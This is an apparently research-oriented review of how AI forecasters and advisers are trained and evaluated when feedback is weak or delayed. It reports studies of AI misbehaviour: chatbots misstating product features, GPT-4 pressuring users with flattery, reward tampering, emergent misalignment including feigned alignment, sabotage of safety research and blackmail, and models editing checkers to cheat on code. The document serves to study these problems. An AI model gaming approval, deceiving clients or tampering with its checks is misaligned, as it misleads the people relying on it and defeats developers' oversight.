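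Even without leaks, chance makes outcomes a noisy signal. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a small model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no with that chance, and scored the model against the draw. The second version did almost as well as the first in one run, but in another its results were closer to those of a third version, which gave the model no information about the answers.

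The training algorithm itself can push forecasts to extremes. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, a standard version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale. The model gave a probability of exactly zero to Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

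*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced this kind of overconfidence to a step in GRPO that divides scores by their spread within each group of answers. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model writes two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event does not happen, the 0% forecast scores higher by 0.01. If it does happen, the 10% forecast scores higher by 0.19. That gap is large enough that the 10% forecast has the higher raw score on average, even though the event is rare. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps the same size, which favours the 0% forecast because it scores higher nine times out of ten.

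In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, removing this step cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the same step can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, so extreme numbers are not the only sign of the problem.

### Market prices and later estimates

When developers cannot wait for an outcome, they can use the price on a betting market instead. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Levy trained a very small model using the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions as targets, and it came closer to them than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The test also measured closeness to market prices, so the result shows that the model learned to imitate the market but not that it could predict events.

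Copying the market price works well when the price is nearly right. If the true chance is 30% and the price implies 40%, copying the price worsens the average Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22. But a reward based on squared distance from the price penalizes a forecaster by 0.25 points for correctly estimating a 90% chance when the price implies 40%.

Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as trading "variance for bias". Outcomes are authoritative but noisy, while prices supply frequent targets that may reflect thin trading or herding. Lee, Yang and colleagues write in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that the better choice depends on how many similar events there are. The price is more informative for a one-off event, but outcomes are better once there are enough similar cases for luck to average out.

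Lee and colleagues also suggest scoring today's forecast against a later price, or against a later estimate by a model that has seen more news. This shortens the wait and brings in new information, but it could reward a forecaster for predicting which story will become popular.

### Rubrics for reasoning

Chai and colleagues argue for scoring the reasoning instead of the outcome. Outcomes may take months to arrive, and scoring them rewards lucky guesses as much as sound judgements. A rubric can give immediate feedback on each stage of the work.

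One forecasting agent periodically condensed its research into notes and started again from them. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage without access to the outcome, judging the search, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the notes. A stage with a fabricated fact or another serious violation scored −1, regardless of how good the rest of the work was.

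The researchers then scored the agent's forecasts against real outcomes, with lower scores being better. After it had learned only to imitate examples of this way of working, the agent scored 0.192 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public test. The better of two rubric-trained versions scored 0.151, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. On 126 Polymarket questions, nearly all about the next few days, rubric training improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, close to the bettors' 0.134. The agent also outperformed its grader, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 when it made its own forecasts but worked without the note-taking system.

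The method did not always help. When the agent took no notes and received one grade for the whole attempt, one training algorithm lowered its accuracy on the Polymarket questions from 69.8% to 65.1%, while the other raised it to 73.8%.

Chai and colleagues prove that a rubric can give the same average training signal as the outcome, with less noise, if the grade for each stage equals the change in the expected final score. An imperfect rubric still gives a better signal if its errors are smaller than the noise it removes, but this comparison assumes that the forecaster's behaviour doesn't change. As training continues, a forecaster can learn to produce more of whatever the rubric overrates, such as perfunctory mentions of competing scenarios or a neat history of small updates.

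They take their comparison of flawed and unflawed attempts to mean that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, but it could equally mean that the flaws did little harm to the forecasts. The improved Brier scores are stronger evidence for rubrics than this comparison. Those scores show that good-looking reasoning and good forecasting went together in this experiment, over short horizons and a brief training run of 680 questions.

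### Consistency and other forecasters' opinions

Evaluators can check a set of forecasts for contradictions without knowing any outcomes. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues describe a test with ten such rules, including that a model must give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

If forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but consistency is little evidence that they are accurate. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event whose true chance is 30%, and a 10% chance to its not happening, passes a consistency check. So does someone who gives 50% to each outcome. Xu and colleagues therefore treat consistency as a diagnostic that is not enough on its own to rank forecasters.

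Another method, reciprocal scoring, scores forecasters on how well they predict the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If the forecasters cannot communicate and each expects the others to look for the truth, their own best estimate is a sensible guess at the others' answer. The incentive to report that estimate is weaker if everyone expects the others to follow a popular view, because a forecaster who disagrees with that view scores higher by repeating it. AI forecasters trained on the same data may also share an error, and they would then get full marks for agreeing.

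### Advice rated before and after its consequences

Advice, like a forecast, often can't be judged right away, because its value depends on what happens after someone follows it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared ratings given immediately with ratings given after a simulated result.

The researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated users on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. The researchers then calculated how well the choice had served the user. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

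A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as the evaluator. When it rated conversations as soon as they ended, training raised satisfaction in all three tasks and lowered users' true benefit. In the shopping task, the average benefit fell below zero, so users would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, although none did.

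With RLHS, the evaluator saw a simulated purchase and its result before giving a rating. Both satisfaction and true benefit then rose during training, and the chatbot in the television example said no option had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each participant chatted with one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and participants gave a second rating. The regret rate is based on whether buyers kept or returned the product.

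| Training feedback | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the result | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so anyone relying on them would have missed the difference. But the training feedback came from a model, and the human study covered only shopping, with chatbot replies written in advance. People who bought nothing also got no new information before the second rating, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could keep its high rating.

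Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, provided that it has no access to the conversation. The chatbot's claims then cannot change the simulated result of a given purchase. But the chatbot can still steer users towards purchases that the simulator overrates. Suppose purchase A has a 60% chance of success, which the simulator estimates correctly, while purchase B has a 40% chance, which the simulator estimates at 70%. Training would favour advice to choose B, even if every statement in the advice were true.

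A simulator is unlikely to be wrong about whether a television has 8K resolution, because that is a fact on a product list, but simulating the result of a company's entry into a new market requires a difficult forecast. If the adviser and the simulator come from the same model, they may make the same mistake, and the simulated result will then seem to confirm the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more adaptable simulations.

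### A week, five years or never

A forecaster whose questions resolve every week can get about 260 rounds of feedback before a single five-year question resolves. Developers may have replaced the model long before then.

Old questions do not fully solve this problem. A model whose knowledge ends in 2025 knows most of what happened between 2021 and 2026, so a question from 2021 would not give it practice at forecasting five years ahead. An older model would know less about those years, but Lee and colleagues point out that older models are less capable. They add that a model trained on outcomes from a short period can learn patterns specific to that period. A model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a recession, and a thousand questions from the same boom do little to reveal the problem.

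Developers therefore train on questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over to longer-range ones. ForecastBench includes questions that look up to ten years ahead, but Chai and colleagues could score only those that had resolved about two weeks after the forecasts. Those scores offer some evidence of how well a system gathers and weighs news, but much less of how well it predicts slow changes in technology or politics, where recent news matters less.

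Some questions never resolve because nobody has defined what would count as an answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education, and suggest using a model's later opinion as the training target. A later model may know more, but its opinion is still a judgement rather than an outcome, however long one waits. A forecaster can therefore learn to give answers that the model would rate highly.

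A conditional forecast can be clearly tested only if its condition comes true. The claim "if the company raises its prices, it will lose a tenth of its customers" remains untested if the company leaves its prices alone. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, only about 50 of 1,000 such forecasts can be scored. Those 50 will also be unrepresentative, because companies tend to raise prices when they expect customers to stay. Expert political forecasters and business advisers face the same difficulty.

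Forecasters can also exaggerate with little risk when their forecast will probably never be tested. Suppose an adviser says that an option has a 90% chance of failing when the true chance is 30%. If the client tries it, the exaggeration adds an average of 0.36 to the adviser's Brier score. If the client has only a 5% chance of trying it, the expected penalty falls to 0.018, and a frightening enough warning can lower that chance further.

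## Professions with weak feedback, and AI strategy advice

People sold advice that nobody could test long before AI systems did, so research on human experts may help predict where AI systems will gain from approval gaming. Weak feedback affects both sides of the break-even comparison. Advisers who never find out how their earlier advice turned out have little chance to improve, so their chance of being right stays low. If clients never find out either, they get no better at telling good advice from bad, so fake advice does almost as well as sound advice and the break-even competence stays high.

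### When experience makes people better

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein say an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the situation contains reliable cues to what is going on and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders, and Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition failed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback on this practice has to be immediate and accurate.

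Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and some of the cues they used had not appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader does not meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Researchers tended to find skill in physicists and error in clinical psychologists, largely because the work was so different. The review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

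| Good performance | Poor performance | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

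Experts did better when problems were predictable and repetitive, came with feedback, and could be split into parts. They also did better at judging things than at judging behaviour. Several of these features also make an AI system's output easy to check. But professions are often too broad to base predictions on. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

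People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls learning environments where this happens "wicked" and those with prompt, accurate feedback "kind". In one of his examples, an early twentieth-century doctor often correctly predicted which patients would soon develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

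Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters is the best-known case of experts with too few reliable cues. According to Kahneman and Klein, their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's results, reports slightly better results. The experts, who averaged 12 years in their fields, beat undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes an equal chance. Kahneman and Klein call the task "simply impossible", which seems too strong if some groups did better than others.

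Clients cannot make up for missing feedback by trusting whoever sounds most certain. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy, and others then believe them more than they should. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt as strongly as ever that he understood each candidate.

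### Why experts fail to learn

The professions on Shanteau's list of poor performers perform poorly for different reasons, and the differences matter for AI. Stockbrokers get feedback every day but have few reliable cues to learn from. An AI system that picks shares cannot fake its returns, but it might win over customers who never compare them with the market's.

Recruiters and admissions officers have useful cues. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed academically, and the formulas predicted better in almost every case. But as the teaching notes *Expertise* point out, recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out. A developer could collect those results and train a system on them, but nobody would learn how the rejected candidates would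 have done.

Managers who decide on mergers are worse off, because few see enough mergers in a career to learn much. AI developers cannot easily supply the missing feedback, since mergers are rare, differ greatly and take years to judge. Poor human performance therefore predicts approval gaming well only where neither the professional nor the developer can get enough data on outcomes.

Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula removes the inconsistency in a person's judgements. A reward model could improve on its human judges in the same way, but it would keep their consistent mistakes, which an AI system can exploit.

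### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists have studied a similar problem from the buyer's side. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for purchases whose quality is expensive to judge even afterwards. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased. Sellers of such goods often both diagnose and treat the problem, so they can do too much, do too little or charge for work they never did.

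Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested possible remedies in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), a laboratory experiment with 936 people. Under a liability rule, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the buyer's problem. Under a verifiability rule, buyers could see which treatment they received, so sellers could not charge for a more expensive one. In theory, either rule should make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability helped a great deal, while verifiability and the chance to build a reputation made little difference. Reputation also did little in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets.

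For AI advice, the equivalent of verifiability is a record of the work, such as which documents the system opened and which calculations it ran. These records are easy to keep, but they show only that the system did the analysis, not whether the analysis was sound or the client needed it.

Liability is harder to apply to strategy advice than to treatments in a laboratory, where everyone can see whether a treatment worked. If sales fall after a company follows advice to raise its prices, the cause could be the advice, the way managers carried it out or a recession. A client who wanted compensation would first have to show that the advice was the cause.

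### A test of feedback with AI advisers

Comparisons between professions cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because chess players and psychiatrists differ in many other ways. Jones and colleagues randomly varied feedback. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. The others saw only a one-line hint.

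On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right on first four questions | Adviser wrong on first four questions |
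|---|---:|---:|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, there was no sign that four wrong answers in a row reduced the adviser's influence.

Feedback made students less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong, but more likely to follow one that had been right, even when it was now misleading them. The 67% had all given up a correct answer. If a system does well on questions whose answers are soon known, clients could therefore come to trust its long-range advice too, where they have much less chance of catching a mistake.

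People who ask for advice are usually less sure of themselves than these students were. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the last question was one on which the student had little confidence. Students adopted the adviser's answer to that question 90% of the time if the adviser had been right on the first four questions and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on them. They rated the adviser that had been right as making fewer errors, but this made little difference to how often they followed it.

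Even with feedback, students could not tell mistakes from deliberate deception. When the adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions, they rated the explanation that it had made errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) almost the same as the explanation that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

The experiments have limits. The students came from one university, earned nothing for being right and had five short conversations in one sitting. Their feedback was immediate and certain, while feedback on real advice is often late and ambiguous, and so may help clients less. The model was also following instructions to persuade, and a system that is honestly mistaken might be more or less convincing. The experiments test how feedback affects the client, not whether weak feedback makes the adviser worse.

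### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, the consulting firm BCG gave some of its junior consultants a strategy problem designed to make OpenAI's GPT-4 fail. Of the 758 consultants in the experiment, 373 worked on this problem and the rest on a creative task. In the problem, a fictional clothing company could invest in only one of its three brands. The consultants had up to an hour to choose the brand, using financial data and interviews with company insiders, and to justify their choice in a note to the chief executive.

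Of the consultants who worked without GPT-4, 85% chose the right brand. Those who used it did 23% worse, which implies that about 65% were right. Consultants who had half an hour of training, which included a warning about this kind of task, did considerably worse than other GPT-4 users, perhaps because the training made them overconfident. Many said they had found the model's reasons very convincing.

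Graders also scored the coherence of the recommendations. The academic paper on the experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4 led consultants to choose the wrong brand more often but improved the quality of their recommendations, even when the brand was wrong.

BCG chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so these figures do not show how often it misled consultants in ordinary work. On the creative task, inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 scored 40% higher than those without it. But the graders scored that task on creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, and nobody found out whether the shoes would sell. Unlike the loss on the clothing problem, the improvement therefore measures graders' approval rather than correctness.

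### When the client pushes back

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how GPT-4 responded when 72 BCG consultants questioned its answers to the clothing problem. The model first gave more statistics supporting its recommendation. If a consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and emphasis on how hard it had worked, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, including claims about the model's credibility and talk of what "we" could achieve.

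Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Two of the three groups that worked on the clothing problem had GPT-4. Those two groups would have had about 249 people, so the 72 were probably those who challenged GPT-4's answers.

Downes (2026), a commentator on education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the problem had a correct answer. The model's age is a real limitation. The doubt about the answer is less convincing because 85% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 gave the same answer, though people with the same training can make the same mistake.

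A good adviser also stands by a sound recommendation, so a model's refusal to back down is misleading only if the model is as firm when it is wrong as when it is right. The study's clothing problem cannot test this, because BCG designed it so that the model would start from a wrong answer.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers backed down in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. A model that backed down was therefore almost certainly defending a false answer, but this happened too rarely to offer much protection. GPT-5, the adviser in the last experiment, never backed down in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 backed down most often.

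### Advice that follows fashion

Researchers seldom know the right answer to a real strategic question, but they can test whether a model's advice changes with the client's situation. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven models choose between two options on seven common business questions, 50 times for each. The questions included whether to compete through a distinctive product or low prices, and whether to use technology to replace workers or assist them.

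Almost every model recommended making distinctive products, assisting workers and focusing on long-term performance. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the client's circumstances. Competing on cost instead of on distinctive products can work very well, as it has for Walmart and Costco.

The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts and more than 15,000 with different clients, all on ChatGPT's GPT-5 model. On the questions about distinctive products and assisting workers, no change of prompt reduced the share of fashionable answers by as much as 2%. Prompts had more effect on the other five questions, but mostly because the model was sensitive to which option came first. Details about the client, such as whether it was a technology startup or a traditional construction company, changed the share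 by an average of 11% and sometimes made the bias stronger.

When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues warn that a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up neither. Advice to do both is also hard to fault, because it includes whichever option turns out to be right.

The fashionable answers may have been right, but advice that hardly changes between clients contains little information about any one client. If a distinctive product is the better strategy for 60% of companies, an adviser that always recommends one will be right 60% of the time without analysing anything, and a fluent one can make its explanation fit any company.

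Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preference to the models' training text, in which words like "collaboration" have pleasant associations and words like "hierarchy" do not. They did not test whether training on human approval strengthens the preference, which would require comparing the same models before and after that training. Trendslop therefore shows that models have an easy, agreeable answer available, but not that training on approval taught them to give it.

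*CCD-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in cultural conflicts, where 17 models chose between responses that reflected different cultures. Every model chose the Nordic response most often, and the median model chose it about twice as often as chance would predict.

Some business decisions do have an answer that a manager can calculate. In the newsvendor problem, a shop has to order stock before it knows how much customers will want. If unsold stock is worthless, the most profitable order is the quantity that will cover demand with probability

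(price − cost) / price

A shop that buys an item for $3 and sells it for $12 should order enough to cover demand 75% of the time. People tend to order too little of such profitable items and too much of less profitable ones. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that language models made the same mistake and chased recent changes in demand more than people do. A manager who knows the formula for order size can catch such errors in a minute, but there is no equivalent formula for choosing a company's strategy.

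*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex decision. Five models moved money between a company's business units after considering conflicting advice from four imaginary executives. A program scored the plans out of 100. Every model did best on following the budget rules (79 to 93) and worst on judging how bold to be (58 to 70). We would expect this if models most readily learn what is easy to check.

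The evidence is thin, however. Dai and colleagues ran each model once on 13 scenarios, and all five models were small or old. Two of the models scored far higher on the scenarios meant to be hardest than on the easy ones, which casts doubt on the scoring. The researchers also based their ideas about boldness partly on studies of which companies had prospered, which cannot show how those companies would have done with a more cautious plan.

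None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may analyse a business problem much better than GPT-4 did, but that would not make clients better at judging the advice.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

AI systems get far more feedback than any human adviser on whether people like their advice. A consultant might learn from the reactions of a few hundred clients in a career, while InstructGPT's training used human rankings for about 33,000 prompts and many more scores from a reward model. In Hogarth's terms, strategy advice is a "kind" environment for learning what clients like but a "wicked" one for learning what works. This is also true for people, but a model can learn what clients like much faster.

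People are also limited in how well they can fake. In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, human advisers changed people's minds 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when the claim was false and contradicted their own answer.

These figures suggest how much an adviser gains by being right. Suppose extra work raises an adviser's chance of being right from 40% to 80%, and honest mistakes are as persuasive as assigned falsehoods. A human adviser would then gain about 13 percentage points more agreement (0.4 × 32), but GPT-5 would gain only 6 (0.4 × 15). If the work took much effort, the AI system would have less reason to do it than the human adviser. However, the difference between the 32-point and 15-point gaps could be due to chance, and the participants had feedback on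 earlier questions, which most clients don't get.

A human adviser usually has a reputation and a licence to lose, and might feel ashamed of committing fraud. But reputation did little in the credence-goods experiment, and in Jones and colleagues' last experiment it mattered more for AI than for people. Participants agreed with GPT-5 on the last question 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, the difference was only six percentage points and could be due to chance. Because clients respond to an AI system's record, a developer has a reason to protect it, but only where clients can find out what it is.

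Clients also have a lifetime's experience of how people bluff and make mistakes, but much less experience of AI errors. Some of these errors, like the revealing file name in Bowkis and colleagues' example, would not occur to a human reviewer.

An AI adviser is easier to test than a human one in one respect. Romasanta and colleagues could ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail of the client's situation at a time. No consulting firm would agree to that, and a human adviser would remember the earlier answers.

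### A ranked prediction

The table ranks kinds of work by their likely break-even competence, starting with the work where a system must be right most often before honesty becomes the better strategy. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and it assumes typical evaluators with no special tools.

| Rank | Kind of work | Nearest human parallel | Main reason for the rank |
|---:|---|---|---|
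| 1 | Strategy advice | Managers deciding on mergers | Nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out |
| 2 | Research proposals | Personnel selectors | Reviewers judge promise and rarely see what became of rejected ideas |
| 3 | Forecasts years ahead | Political forecasters | The outcome arrives too late to affect approval |
| 4 | Long reports | Intelligence analysts | Readers check only a small part |
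| 5 | Factual answers | Accountants | A source can settle the question, but many readers do not look |
| 6 | Forecasts days or weeks ahead, scored on outcomes | Weather forecasters | Persuasion cannot change the score |
| 7 | Proofs and tested code | Mathematicians | A computer does the checking |

The order of the second and third ranks is the least certain. Someone can test a research idea in months if it is worth the money, but a proposal gives its author more ways to impress than a single probability does. Weather forecasters are a good parallel only for routine work, since they predict temperature and rain better than hail.

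Much of the cheating researchers have recorded so far is in coding, which is at the bottom of the table. This does not contradict the ranking, because tests make cheating in code unusually easy to count, and many of the experiments used tasks that no honest attempt could pass. To test the ranking, researchers would need to compare how often evaluators approve sound and faked versions of each kind of work.

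For each kind of work, researchers could collect right answers, honest mistakes and deliberate fakes, then give them to the usual evaluators for the usual length of time. Si and colleagues came close to this by having reviewers score research ideas before and after testing. For strategy advice, researchers would need problems with a known answer, like BCG's, or a simulated market where they could also try the rejected option.

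The ranking would be wrong if clients could tell sound strategy advice from advice that only looks sound as well as readers can tell true factual answers from false ones. It would also be in doubt if training AI systems on approval led evaluators to accept many more faulty programs but hardly any more bad advice.

Recruitment would allow a more direct test of whether feedback is the cause. An employer could have an AI system write assessments of job candidates, then tell some recruiters how earlier hires had performed and tell others nothing. If the recruiters who learned how earlier hires had performed were just as easily misled by persuasive but wrong assessments, weak feedback would not explain why such assessments succeed.

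## Does approval gaming spread from weakly checked tasks to checked ones

The same model often gives strategy advice and writes code, so if it learns to game the approval of clients who cannot check its advice, it could also game approval when it writes code that a computer can check. Whether it does depends on what the model learns from lenient approval. It might learn a separate habit for each kind of task, a general drive to appear successful, or a policy of gaming only where it expects not to be caught.

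| What the model has learned | On code with thorough tests | On the same code, if it believes nobody will run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Works as before | Works as before |
| A general drive to appear successful | Tries more often to get round the tests | Fakes more often |
| Gaming only where it expects not to be caught | Works honestly | Fakes more often |

A general drive to game approval would mainly produce more attempts to cheat on tested tasks. It would not necessarily get more bad code accepted, because sound tests reject a fake whatever the motive. If a model tried to cheat on 5% of tested tasks, it would have a 0.6% chance of completing 100 of them without an attempt. A clean record on tested tasks is therefore good evidence against a general drive, but it does not rule out gaming confined to unchecked work. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate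 in frontier LLMs*, a forum post, warns that models could learn which misbehaviour people can detect and regularly engage in the kind people cannot.

### The early experiments

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained AI assistants on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks to study whether simple forms of gaming, such as telling people what they want to hear, could lead to more serious ones. According to Wang and colleagues, success at the easier kinds of gaming made the later kinds more likely, and in some cases a model tampered with its own reward without any training on tampering.

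This experiment comes closest, among the early ones, to testing whether gaming spreads from weakly checked work. But the researchers had made every stage exploitable, so the results show only how a model behaves when it can tamper with the check.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models by imitation instead of rewards. The models learned from sample conversations in which an assistant exploited flaws in how people judged low-stakes tasks, many of which had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and in more serious ways. Some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating, an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. However, most of the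 examples showed deliberate cheating, so they taught it much more intensively than evaluators who occasionally miss a mistake would.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on real coding tasks from its own development work. The researchers described possible exploits in the prompt or in synthetic documents used in earlier training. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Rogero reports that RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

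Changing the training prompt worked better. In a method called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models still cheated but did not become more broadly misaligned. One explanation is that a model learns something worse about its own character from breaking a rule than from doing what it is allowed to do. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that researchers still don't understand well why it works.

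### Replications with mixed results

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Across five training runs without a protective "inoculation" prompt, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With inoculation prompts, the average score was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

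They also tried giving the model the same reassurance before this training, using about 56,000 documents they wrote that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After training on these documents, the model spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated view of cheating therefore does not reliably predict what it will learn from cheating.

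Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute only partly reproduced Anthropic's results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models on competitive programming problems with three exploitable flaws. Most learned to cheat, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 7B framed a human colleague for a trading violation in 65% of tests, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of general questions.

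The team also tried six training prompts, with one run for each. On the two tests with the most misbehaviour, it was most common with prompts that permitted cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks, without teaching them about the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but scores on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's paper stayed close to zero. They also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model that cheating was evil while still rewarding it for cheating, and still found none.

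Both of these models could still become emergently misaligned, and did when they learned by imitation instead. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that teaching a model about exploits in advance might lead it to associate cheating with a bad character. The evidence for this is mixed, because Anthropic found the effect even when it described the exploits only in the prompt.

Published experiments may also overstate how often the effect occurs. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching models to cheat had failed. This is second-hand, but publication bias would be unsurprising.

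Where the effect does occur, a measure based on coding exploits may give early warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), this measure began to rise about 45 training steps before models started giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It also accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers between saved versions of the model, but much of that correlation could arise because the measure and the misaligned answers both increased during training. The lead time is better evidence of a connection, though it does not prove that one caused the other.

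### How far cheating itself spreads

Sabotage and blackmail are much more extreme than approval gaming. A model could become more likely to cheat on other tasks without becoming malicious, and the evidence for this is stronger.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The models submitted their answers as code and could also edit the program that checked them. The models first trained on about 15,600 sample solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the samples contained cheating, because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any solution that passed.

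After training, the model Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles. The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval set. Among solutions that passed the tests the models could see, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. Another AI model identified the cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

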